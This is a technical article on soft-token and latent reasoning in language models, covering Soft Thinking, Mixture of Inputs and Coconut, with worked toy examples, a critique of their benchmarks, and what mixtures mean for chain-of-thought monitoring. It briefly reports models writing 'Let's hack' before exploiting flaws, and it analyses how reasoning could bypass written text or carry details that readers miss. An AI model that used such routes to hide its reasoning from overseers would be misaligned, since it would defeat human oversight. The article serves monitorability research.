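# Soft-token reasoning: can a weighted mixture of word embeddings be read as thought?

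## How a language model feeds its own output back to itself

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed list is to come next. To write a paragraph, or to work through a problem before answering, it repeats this computation many times, each time using the previous round's output as part of its input. Ordinarily, the model feeds back a single token. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed soft-token reasoning, in which the model instead feeds back a weighted average of the vectors of many candidate tokens. People who oversee AI systems have come to rely on the text that a model writes while it works. A weighted average of vectors is not text, although anyone with access to the model can print it as a list of words with percentages.

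### One step of generation

Text enters the model as tokens, the words and word-pieces of its vocabulary. Vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens are common. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next as a chain of matrix operations. Each token starts as a list of 150,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the token's own place. Multiplying that list by the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, picks out the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. For a single token, this gives the same result as looking up a row in a table, but the multiplication also works on a list with several non-zero entries, and soft-token methods depend on that.

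The embedding then goes up through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector at each position, mixes in information from earlier positions, and passes a revised vector to the layer above. The vector at a position after any layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, another matrix, the output layer, converts the final hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax sharpens the distribution if the temperature is below 1 and flattens it if the temperature is above 1. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and that token's embedding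 becomes the input at the next position.

Suppose a toy model has only three possible next tokens, Paris, Lyon and Rome, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Its output layer scores each token by multiplying the hidden state and the token's embedding number by number and adding the results. If the final hidden state after "The capital of France is" is (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, to get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the model samples Paris, the next step receives (1, 0), the same vector it would receive if Paris had a probability of 0.99, or of 0.34 with the other two just behind.

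This process, called discrete decoding, passes little information back to the model. A choice among 150,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits, and less when some tokens are more likely than others. The model assigns a probability to each of the 150,000 tokens, but discrete decoding discards these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues object that choosing one token at an uncertain step commits the model to a single branch of reasoning, and that if this branch is wrong, the tokens that follow are wasted.

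The amount of information lost by keeping only one token varies from step to step. The usual measure of a distribution's spread is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The toy distribution has an entropy of 1.20 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three tokens. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.16 bits, and dropping the two minor candidates would lose almost nothing. A mixed embedding can therefore differ much from an ordinary token's embedding only when the entropy is well above zero.

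### Three things that can go back in

The toy model makes the options easy to compare.

| What the next step receives | In the toy model | Passes through the vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding of one token | (1, 0) | Yes |
| A mixed embedding, each token weighted by its probability | (0.67, 0.24) | Yes |
| The final hidden state itself | (2, 1) | No |

The hidden-state version came before soft tokens. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) named it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, and a second marker switches it back to writing. Between the markers, the final hidden state at each position directly becomes the input embedding at the next. Butt and colleagues point out that feeding the hidden state back this way bypasses the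 expansion to vocabulary size and back, along with softmax and the temperature. Latent steps produce no token, and Hao and colleagues do not intend them to map back to language.

A model has to be trained to work this way. Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small and now very old model, and first trained it on ordinary worked solutions. They then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, starting with the first step, then the first two, and so on, and scored the model only on the remaining text. A continuous thought therefore only has to help predict the text that follows, and need not resemble the sentence it replaced. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer directly and 42.9% for one that wrote out its steps. On ProsQA, a logic test they designed to require search, Coconut scored 97.0%,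 compared with 77.5% for written steps. But the same training schedule with no continuous thoughts in place of the deleted steps scored 95.5%, so the ProsQA result is weaker evidence for continuous thoughts than it looks.

Later work has stayed with fairly small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on three, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest why larger models may be harder. In models below about 7 billion parameters, the embedding matrix and the output layer usually share the same numbers, as they do in the toy model, so a hidden state lies in roughly the same space as the inputs. Larger models usually keep the two separate, which makes a raw hidden state a poor fit as an input, and Zhang and colleagues say this gap is hard to close even with extensive retraining. They instead turn the hidden state into probabilities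 over the vocabulary and use those to average embeddings that the model already accepts.

### Reading a hidden state as words

Researchers can still try to put a hidden state into words afterwards. The most common tool, the logit lens, applies the output layer and softmax to a hidden state from any layer, which works because hidden states have the same shape at every layer. Suppose the toy model's hidden state halfway through its layers was (0, 1). The output layer would give Paris, Lyon and Rome scores of 0, 1 and 0, which softmax would turn into probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. On this reading, Lyon was ahead at the halfway point and Paris overtook it in a later layer.

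Hao and colleagues decoded a continuous thought this way on a maths word problem, and the top tokens matched intermediate quantities in the calculation. Their test on ProsQA, whose puzzles consist of chains of made-up categories, was more revealing. They cut the latent phase short, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability of each category it might name first. After one continuous thought the top candidate was "lempus", at 0.33. After two it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which descends from a different first step, "grimpus". Someone who recorded only the top candidate each time would have seen the model switch branches for no visible reason.

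The lens has two known weaknesses. The first is that training never prepares intermediate hidden states for the output layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which used only the last ten layers, warns that the resulting probabilities can be badly calibrated, especially in lower layers. The second weakness matters more for soft tokens. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes a high readout as evidence about what a hidden state represents, which does not establish that the model uses it in later computation. To test for use, that study altered the hidden states and looked for effects. Soft tokens avoid the calibration problem because their probabilities are the exact weights used to build the next input. The problem of use remains, since the next step may not use Lyon even though it makes up 24% of the toy mixture.

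### What overseers get from written reasoning

A reasoning model given a hard problem writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, defines monitorability as how well one can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which the second model plans them. That text can be explicit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

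A habit of explicitness could fade, so Korbak and colleagues rest the stronger part of their case on how a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, moves information around. Within the stack, information travels upward through the layers and sideways to later positions. A layer can draw on what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but never on what a higher layer computed there. However long the text, then, a chain of dependent steps that stays inside the hidden states runs out after as many layers as the model has. With 48 layers, the result of the forty-eighth can reach the first layer again by only one route: it has to become a token, and that token has to come in at the bottom as the next input. Longer chains of reasoning must pass through written tokens, and a monitor can read those. (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the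 Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number that researchers can compute for a given architecture.)

The argument guarantees that the tokens contain information the model needs, but not that anyone can understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models do not do this by default, because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. They also distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning from easier tasks where it merely tends to write it out. On the easier tasks, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of good behaviour, because any bad reasoning could have taken place in the hidden states. Even on hard tasks, the model may write out only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some dangerous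 actions may need very little reasoning.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less complete or harder to understand. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-120B for reasoning more briefly. After 200 training steps, an AI judge's score for the completeness and clarity of the reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of difficult science questions.

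Models need to write out their reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. In the AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better next-token prediction and some changes of architecture both improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and they expect monitoring to get harder as models scale. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, a co-author of the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Astra may be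 a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers several times, according to a press report cited by draganover (2026) in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. If so, it gets more serial steps per token than its layer count would suggest.

Feeding back raw hidden states goes further and removes the written bottleneck while the model is in latent mode. Korbak and colleagues cite Coconut among their examples when they warn of architectures that might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Soft tokens are harder to classify. Information from the top layer returns to the bottom without becoming a word, but it passes through the vocabulary, so every step produces a printable list of words with probabilities, such as Paris 67%, Lyon 24%, Rome 9%. Does such a list still give overseers the benefit they get from a written word?

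### Two senses of legibility

Whether a mixture of word embeddings can be read as thought depends on why someone is reading it. An overseer wants to learn what the model goes on to use, and a reasoning state is legible to the extent that it shows this. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), which studies a Google DeepMind model that passes mixtures between its steps, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Variable transparency is whether people understand the intermediate snapshots of a model's state. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output.

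A reader who understands each sentence of written reasoning can usually follow the argument from one to the next, even if the argument on the page is not always the one that produced the answer. With mixtures, a reader can easily understand each step without knowing how the model used it in the next. For example, "Paris 67%, Lyon 24%, Rome 9%" is clear as a snapshot, but it doesn't show whether the next step worked with Paris and Lyon side by side or treated the mixture as a slightly imprecise version of Paris. If it worked with both, a transcript of only the top token at each step omits a line of reasoning that may decide the answer. If it used only Paris, an overseer who studies the full list will spend time on an alternative that had no effect.

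## Building the mixture: Soft Thinking and Mixture of Inputs

In May 2025 two research groups published ways to feed mixtures of embeddings back to a language model without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues' Soft Thinking replaces the chosen token entirely with the mixture. Mixture of Inputs, which Zhuang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025), still samples one token at every step but blends in some of the probabilities that discrete decoding would throw away. Both methods use the model's existing embedding matrix, but they differ greatly in how far they move the input from ordinary text.

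### One step of Soft Thinking

The model scores every token in the vocabulary as usual. The program then builds the next input in four operations.

1. It divides the scores by a temperature of 0.6 and applies softmax.
2. It drops unlikely tokens. Top-k filtering keeps the 30 most probable, top-p filtering keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach 95%, and a last cut keeps the *n* most probable of those. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 worked best for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.
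3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. It multiplies each remaining token's embedding by its probability and adds the results. In symbols, the mixed embedding is ẽ = Σ p_k e_k.

In the toy model, a temperature of 0.6 sharpens the probabilities of Paris, Lyon and Rome to 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03. Paris and Lyon together pass the 95% mark, so Rome drops out, and rescaling gives 0.84 and 0.16. The next input is therefore (0.84, 0.16) instead of the (0.67, 0.24) that the unfiltered probabilities would have given. With these settings, the mixture has moved well towards the top token before it enters the model, although Zhang and colleagues describe a soft token as preserving the full distribution.

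The model uses mixtures only during the thinking phase. When the top token is the marker that ends this phase, the program switches to discrete decoding, so the answer is ordinary text. To display the reasoning, Zhang and colleagues print the top token at each step, and they call the result highly readable.

The method seems to need a large model. In the notes published with their code, Zhang and colleagues warn that results are weaker at 7 billion parameters and below, and perhaps up to 14 billion. They suspect that these models' smaller hidden states lie close to the embeddings of unrelated tokens, which add noise to the average.

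### Cold Stop

None of the models in these tests had been trained on mixed embeddings. After a long run of them, a model may start repeating itself and continue until it reaches the length limit, which was 32,768 tokens here. Zhang and colleagues added a rule called Cold Stop to end such runs early.

At each step, the program computes the entropy of the soft token, using natural logarithms. If the entropy is below a threshold, a counter goes up by one; otherwise it resets to zero. When the counter reaches a set length, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model has to answer. The suggested values in the published code are a threshold of 0.01 and a length of 256 steps. With two candidates, an entropy of 0.01 means the top token has about 99.9% of the probability, so this rule ends the thinking only after 256 almost certain tokens in a row.

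Zhang and colleagues explain the rule as a way to stop once the model is confident. But entropy measures confidence about the next token, which can be high even when confidence in the answer is low. The rule probably catches loops because repeated text is very predictable.

### One pass in place of every path

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why mixtures should help. Given a question x, a model could write any of an enormous number of reasoning texts, each of which leads to a given answer y with some probability. The model's overall probability for y adds up all of these texts, weighted by how likely the model is to write them:

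p(y | x) = Σ p(t₁ | x) Σ p(t₂ | x, t₁) … Σ p(t_m | x, t₁ … t_{m−1}) p(y | x, t₁ … t_m)

Each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, there are already 22.5 billion two-token texts, so nobody can compute the total directly.

The argument removes the sums one at a time. If each token is a list of zeros with a single 1, the probability-weighted average of all possible first tokens is the soft token c₁. The outermost sum averages the model's results over the possible first tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead average the inputs and run the model once:

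Σ p(t₁ | x) p(y | x, t₁) ≈ p(y | x, c₁)

They repeat this step for the second token, conditioning on c₁, and continue until a single pass through the mixtures c₁ to c_m replaces the whole sum.

Replacing the average of a function's outputs with the function of the average input is exact if the function is linear, meaning that a 60/40 blend of two inputs always produces a 60/40 blend of their outputs. Language models are not linear. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) shows that the replacement would fail even if only the final softmax were nonlinear. Blending the inputs would then blend the scores, and softmax would turn the averaged scores into a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, whereas the path sum uses an ordinary average.

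Suppose two next words are equally likely, and the model would give the right answer with probability 99% after one and 50% after the other. The true average is 74.5%. Averaging the scores is equivalent to multiplying the odds, 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, and taking the square root, which gives about 10 to 1, or 91%. If the first word instead had 98% of the probability, the true average would be 98.0% and averaging the scores with those weights would give 98.9%, so the error would fall from 16 points to less than one.

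So the approximation works well when one token has nearly all the probability, but then only one path is worth following, and discrete decoding would follow it anyway. The approximation is least accurate when several tokens compete, which is when a sum over paths could change the answer. These uncertain steps are also rare. *SeLaR* (Fu and Luo, 2026) found that most of Qwen3-8B's reasoning steps have low entropy and only a few are uncertain. *The Illusion of Superposition* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured an average entropy of 0.18 in QwQ-32B's mixtures, roughly what a 96/4 split between two tokens gives.

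Real models are much less linear than the softmax alone would make them. Backour filled one slot in a prompt with a blend of three word embeddings, for example half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked what colour it was. A faithful average would be 50% red, 25% green and 25% blue. Across six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the first word's colour got 99.5%. Backour also scored how well models preserve blends of two words, with 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for a hard switch at the halfway point. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 0.63 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.13 at 27 billion. Copies of these two models with random weights scored 0.82 and 0.61, so training at least doubled each model's shortfall from a perfect score.

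Repeating the swap at every step also loses information about which words go together. If a text could continue equally well with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the first soft token is half "New" and half "Los", and the second is half "York" and half "Angeles". "New Angeles" then gets as much weight as "New York", whereas the exact sum keeps each first word paired with its own second word.

The proportions drift too. In the exact sum, if 60% of the probability starts down branch A, then A's share stays at 60% however long the texts get. Backour analysed what happens to this share when the layers are perfectly linear and softmax is applied again at each step. Let u be the lead of one branch over the other, so that a 60/40 split has u = 0.2. If neither branch has an outside advantage, the next lead is

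u′ = tanh(L u / 2)

where L measures how differently the two branches rank the next pair of tokens. When L is above 2, the lead grows, and when it is below 2, the lead shrinks until a 70/30 mixture looks the same as a 30/70 one. With L = 4, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, then 82/18, 93/7 and 97/3. In 50-step runs based on Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, L stayed mostly above 2.

Discrete decoding also makes errors, since a single sample can easily miss the best path. But those errors average out over many samples, whose answers approach the true sum. Soft Thinking makes no random choices while it reasons, so running it again produces the same mixtures and the same error, apart from small numerical differences. The path-sum argument is a reason to try mixtures, but only testing can show whether they help.

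### Soft Thinking's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on four sets of maths and science questions and three sets of programming problems. These are the maths and science scores for QwQ-32B, in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Always the top token | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 97.66 | 97.00 | 98.00 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 76.88 | 80.00 | 83.33 |
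| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 96.67 | 96.57 | 96.81 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.17 | 65.15 | 67.17 |
| Average | 83.84 | 84.68 | 86.32 |

The average rose by 2.48 points over ordinary sampling, and the reasoning shortened by 11.6%, from 6,472 tokens to 5,719. The other two models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gained 1.71 and 1.11 points. On programming, the three models' averages rose by 0.48 to 0.90 points.

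About two-thirds of QwQ-32B's gain comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Soft Thinking solved 25 of them, ordinary sampling solved 23 on average, and always choosing the most likely token solved 24. A difference of one or two problems could easily be luck.

The way the scores were chosen also favoured Soft Thinking. For ordinary sampling, Zhang and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem under one group of settings. For Soft Thinking, they tried four entropy thresholds and four lengths for Cold Stop, then reported the best combination. The commands published with their code run each problem once. The best of up to 16 noisy scores will usually beat an average of 16, even if the methods are equally good. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) later ran plain Soft Thinking themselves and found no gain.

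The savings in length need a similar correction, because Zhang and colleagues counted tokens only on problems the model solved. A method that fails on the hardest problems drops its longest solutions from the count and so looks more efficient. Their test of Cold Stop on AIME 2024 shows this effect.

| QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 | Without Cold Stop | With Cold Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 73.33% | 83.33% |
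| Average tokens, solved problems | 9,457 | 10,627 |
| Average tokens, all problems | 12,991 | 11,445 |

The version without Cold Stop uses fewer tokens on average if only solved problems are counted. Fu and Luo suggest measuring tokens per correct answer, which is the average length over all problems divided by the share solved. By that measure the version with Cold Stop uses fewer, at about 13,700 tokens compared with about 17,700 without it.

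The same test casts doubt on whether the mixtures caused the higher scores. Without Cold Stop, Soft Thinking scored 73.33% on AIME 2024, below the 76.88% of ordinary sampling. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 56.98% without Cold Stop and 62.72% with it, compared with 62.00% for ordinary sampling. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried Cold Stop with discrete decoding on AIME 2024, and neither the score nor the average length changed. Cold Stop seems mostly to correct problems that the mixtures cause.

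Models are also sensitive to the weights. When Zhang and colleagues gave the top five tokens equal weight, QwQ-32B solved two of the 30 AIME problems. When they fed back the raw hidden state, as Coconut does, but without Coconut's training, the model solved none and ran to the length limit every time. A model that hasn't been trained on mixtures can handle them when they are close to a single token, as most of those in Soft Thinking are.

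### Mixture of Inputs

Mixture of Inputs keeps its mixtures close to one token by design. At each step the program samples a token exactly as in discrete decoding and adds it to the text. It changes only the next input, blending the sampled token's embedding with those of the tokens it might have sampled.

Zhuang and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to set the weights. They treat the model's probabilities as a prior belief about the right weights and the sampled token as one observation. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a list of weights that add up to one. Its parameters behave like counts of earlier observations. Token i starts with a count of H p_i, where p_i is its probability and H is the normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the model's distribution divided by its maximum, log V, for a vocabulary of V tokens. H therefore lies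 between 0 and 1. The sampled token receives an extra count of β + 1 − H, where the user chooses β.

Adding the counts and dividing by their total, which is always β + 1, gives the weight of each token:

w_i = (H p_i + (β + 1 − H) y_i) / (β + 1)

Here y_i is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. The formula takes a share H/(β + 1) of the input from the distribution and the rest from the sampled token. Zhuang and colleagues describe the weights as approaching the plain distribution when H approaches 1, but that holds only if β is close to zero. With β = 1, half of the input still comes from the sampled token even at maximum entropy.

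H almost never gets near 1 in practice, because the formula divides the entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. With a vocabulary of only those three tokens, H would be 0.90 / log 3, or 0.82. With 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them at zero probability, H is 0.90 / log 150,000, or 0.075.

| | First token | Second token (sampled) | Third token |
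|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weight with a vocabulary of 3 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Weight with a vocabulary of 150,000 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.004 |

The model is equally unsure among the three candidates in both cases, but with a realistic vocabulary the input is almost entirely the sampled token. Even with ten equally likely candidates, the sampled one would get 91% of the weight. At the average entropy that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured for QwQ-32B, the distribution would supply less than 1% of the input. Mixture of Inputs therefore stays close to ordinary text, and someone who reads the sampled tokens sees nearly all of the input by weight. Soft Thinking would instead weight the three candidates by their probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, unless filtering changed them.

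### Small mixtures, modest gains

Zhuang and colleagues tested four open models on four tasks and averaged five runs of each. Scores rose in 15 of the 16 model-task combinations, and the average gain over all 16 was 1.8 points. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, which dropped 0.23 points on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The same model had the largest gain, from 72.03% to 78.75% on Count Down 4, a puzzle that involves reaching a target by doing arithmetic on four given numbers. QwQ-32B's average over the four tasks rose from 72.86% to 74.15%, and the extra calculation slowed its output by less than 4%.

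These comparisons are more careful than those for Soft Thinking, though not entirely even. On AIME and Count Down 4, Zhuang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method. They tried 12 combinations of temperature and top-p for ordinary sampling, and 72 settings for Mixture of Inputs (the same 12, each with six values of β). On the other two tasks, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, they fixed all settings in advance. The average gain was 2.3 points on the two tuned tasks and 1.3 on the two fixed ones, so some of the overall gain may come from the wider search. When they reused the settings tuned on the first two tasks for the other two, all eight combinations of model and task improved, by 1.2 points on average, so Mixture of Inputs does seem to give these models a small benefit.

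It is less clear why mixing in so little of the distribution would help. Zhuang and colleagues report that β affected scores more than temperature or top-p. Yet at QwQ-32B's average entropy, raising β across its whole range, from ¼ to 8, lowers the distribution's share of the input only from about 1.2% to 0.2%. Rare uncertain steps might account for much of the effect, since the share is several times larger at those steps. β's ranking may also be inflated, because the statistical measure behind it tends to rank settings higher when they have more values to choose from, and β had six, top-p four and temperature three.

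Zhuang and colleagues also tried feeding back the plain distribution, without the extra weight on the sampled token, which is Soft Thinking's weighted average without Cold Stop. QwQ-32B's average fell from 72.86% to 60.96%, and its largest drop was on LiveCodeBench, from 76.32% to 53.42%. The averages of two other models also fell. Gemma-3-27B's rose slightly, from 40.09% to 41.36%, and Nemotron-Super-49B did better on AIME with the plain distribution than with either alternative. Plain mixtures are therefore not always harmful, but they are risky over long stretches of text, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues saw when they switched Cold Stop off.

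Fu and Luo's SeLaR limits the risk by using mixtures only at uncertain steps. It computes the entropy of the *k* most probable tokens and divides by log k instead of log V, so uncertainty among the leading candidates is no longer obscured by the size of the vocabulary. The model receives one ordinary token if the result is below a threshold, and otherwise a mixture that SeLaR pushes away from the top token by an amount that grows with the entropy. On Qwen3-8B, SeLaR raised the average over five tests from 79.68% to 83.56%, with thresholds chosen separately for each test.

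After the push, the input weights no longer match the model's probabilities. With k = 3 and candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights become 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18, so the second candidate outweighs the first. If the leading candidate's probability is low enough, its weight becomes negative. An overseer who saw only the probabilities at such a step would get the order of the candidates wrong, and would need the weights after the push to know what went into the model.

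## What a weighted average of word vectors can carry

An overseer could save any of three objects at each step to record what a soft-token model feeds back to itself. The sizes below are roughly those of QwQ-32B, and the last column continues the toy model with Paris, Lyon and Rome.

| Object | Contents | Size | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state, h | The vector that leaves the last layer | 5,120 numbers | (2, 1) |
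| Soft token, p | One probability for each token | 150,000 numbers | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |
| Mixed embedding, ẽ | The token embeddings averaged with p as weights | 5,120 numbers | (0.67, 0.24) |

The program converts the hidden state into a soft token, then the soft token into a mixed embedding. Any information from the top layer that these two conversions lose does not get back to the bottom layer.

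### From hidden state to soft token

An unfiltered soft token contains enough information to work out the hidden state behind it. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. In the toy model, log(0.67/0.09) is about 2 and log(0.24/0.09) is about 1. Rome always scores 0, because its embedding is (0, 0), so Paris must have scored 2 and Lyon 1, and those two scores make up the hidden state.

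In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, a hidden state of d numbers can be recovered up to a fixed linear transformation from d log ratios, which take d + 1 probabilities to compute. Anyone who knows the output layer can undo that transformation. The proof needs tokens whose output vectors are sufficiently different, so in practice Nazir and colleagues use about 100 more tokens than the minimum. In a large model whose hidden state has 5,120 numbers, the remaining probabilities, nearly 145,000 of them, add no information because those same numbers determine them.

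### From soft token to mixed embedding

The second conversion can lose information. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, point out that infinitely many soft tokens can give the same mixed embedding, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the embedding has dimensions. Matching all 5,120 numbers in the vector and making the weights add up to one gives 5,121 equations. With 150,000 weights, that leaves nearly 145,000 independent ways to change them slightly without changing the vector.

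Suppose the toy vocabulary had a fourth token, Marseille, with the embedding (0.5, 0.5). A soft token that is half Paris and half Lyon would then have the same mixed embedding as one that is entirely Marseille. An overseer who saved only the vector and looked up the closest token would record "Marseille", even if the model had given Marseille zero probability.

Such collisions are rarer than the count of equations suggests, because models cannot produce every possible distribution. If the output layer uses the same weights as the embedding matrix, as in many small models, Marseille's score always lies halfway between those of Paris and Lyon, so it can never exceed both. A model with shared weights and no filtering never produces two different distributions with the same mixed embedding. This is because the mixed embedding is the gradient of log Σ exp(e_i · h), a strictly convex function of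 the hidden state h, and such a function never has the same gradient at two points. Models that keep the two matrices separate have no such guarantee.

Filtering also helps, because two different mixtures of 15 tokens each can produce the same vector only if the 30 or fewer embeddings involved satisfy an exact equation, which is very unlikely in a space of 5,120 dimensions. In principle, the vector then determines which tokens were mixed, but finding them would mean searching through an enormous number of possible sets.

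Recovering the weights from the vector is hard or impossible, but an overseer can avoid the problem by saving the soft token's weights when the program builds the vector. Anyone with those weights and the embedding matrix can recompute the vector.

The weights don't take much space either. At 32 bits per number, 150,000 probabilities take 600 kilobytes, or 3.6 gigabytes for 6,000 steps of reasoning. Storing the log ratios of Nazir and colleagues instead would take about 120 megabytes. If a filter keeps only 15 tokens per step, a list of those tokens and their weights takes less than one megabyte for the whole run. That list is enough to reconstruct the input to the next step, but reconstructing the hidden state would require the log ratios or the full distribution from before the filter.

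### What limits a mixture

In 5,120 dimensions, 150,000 word embeddings almost always span the whole space, so any vector equals some combination of them, with positive and negative multiples allowed. For example, the toy model's hidden state, (2, 1), is twice Paris plus once Lyon. There are therefore normally no "off-vocabulary directions", meaning directions that no combination of words can reach, in which a mixed embedding could carry hidden content.

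The weights of a mixture cannot be negative and must add up to one, so every mixture lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In the toy model, this region is the triangle with corners at Paris, Lyon and Rome. The mixed embedding (0.67, 0.24) lies inside it, but the hidden state (2, 1) lies outside, so it is not a mixture. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models can process mixtures without extra training because mixtures stay within the hull.

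A top-k filter makes the region much smaller. If the filter keeps 15 tokens, each mixture lies in a 14-dimensional piece of the 5,120-dimensional space, with the 15 embeddings as its corners. All such pieces together still have zero volume, so random noise added to a mixture will almost certainly move it outside them. This is a problem for one of the methods in "Training models to reason with mixtures".

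Any information that a mixture carries unnoticed must therefore be in the exact weights or in the unlikely tokens. A printout of "Paris 67%, Lyon 24%, Rome 9%" looks the same whether Paris had 66.6% or 67.4%, and it leaves out a fourth token at 0.2%. A full record of the weights contains both details, though a reader may not know how to interpret them.

### How much of the hidden state gets through

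One way to measure what a mixture carries is to change the hidden state slightly and see how far the mixed embedding moves. Let E be the embedding matrix and W the output layer, each with one row per token. The scores are W h, softmax turns them into p, and the mixed embedding is Eᵀp. At a temperature of 1, the chain rule gives

∂ẽ/∂h = Eᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W

(At other temperatures, the right-hand side is divided by the temperature.) W and E stay the same at every step, so the part in brackets determines how much gets through. It is a square table, with a row and a column for each token, of how the probabilities respond to the scores. The diagonal entries, p_i(1 − p_i), show how fast a token's probability rises with its own score. The other entries, −p_i p_j, show how fast it falls as another token's score rises. For Paris, Lyon and Rome, a small rise in Paris's score raises Paris's probability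 by 0.22 times that amount, and lowers Lyon's by 0.16 times and Rome's by 0.06 times.

These entries are close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, so very little of whatever else the hidden state contains reaches the next input. For two tokens, the diagonal entry is 0.25 at an even split, 0.038 at 96/4 and 0.001 at 99.9/0.1. In the toy model, raising the first number of the hidden state from 2 to 2.1 moves the mixed embedding from (0.665, 0.245) to (0.687, 0.229). If the hidden state were (10, 1), Paris would already have 99.98% of the probability, and the same increase would move the first number of the mixed embedding by only about 0.00002.

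The second limit comes from the number of tokens in the mixture. Their probabilities add up to one, so when some tokens gain probability, others must lose it. With k tokens, the table therefore has rank k − 1, meaning that the probabilities can change in only k − 1 independent directions. After a cut to 15 tokens, small changes in the hidden state can move the mixed embedding in at most 14 independent directions. Small changes along the other 5,106 directions of the hidden state have no effect on it.

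Soft Thinking's filter shows this in the toy model. Once it drops Rome, the mixture must lie on the line between Paris and Lyon, and its position depends on the difference between their scores. The hidden states (2, 1) and (5, 4) both give (0.84, 0.16). If the filter leaves a single token, the rank is zero. Soft Thinking sets top-p to 95%, so this happens whenever the top token alone reaches 95%. A 96/4 split, for example, goes back into the model as an ordinary token.

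The rank limit applies to changes that keep the same tokens in the mixture. A larger change may replace one token with another, which makes the mixed embedding jump. The choice of tokens therefore also carries information, and a count of bits has to include it.

### Capacity in bits

The capacity of each kind of input depends on how many different values it could take.

| What goes back in | Assumptions | Capacity |
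|---|---|---|
| One token | Any of 150,000 tokens | 17 bits |
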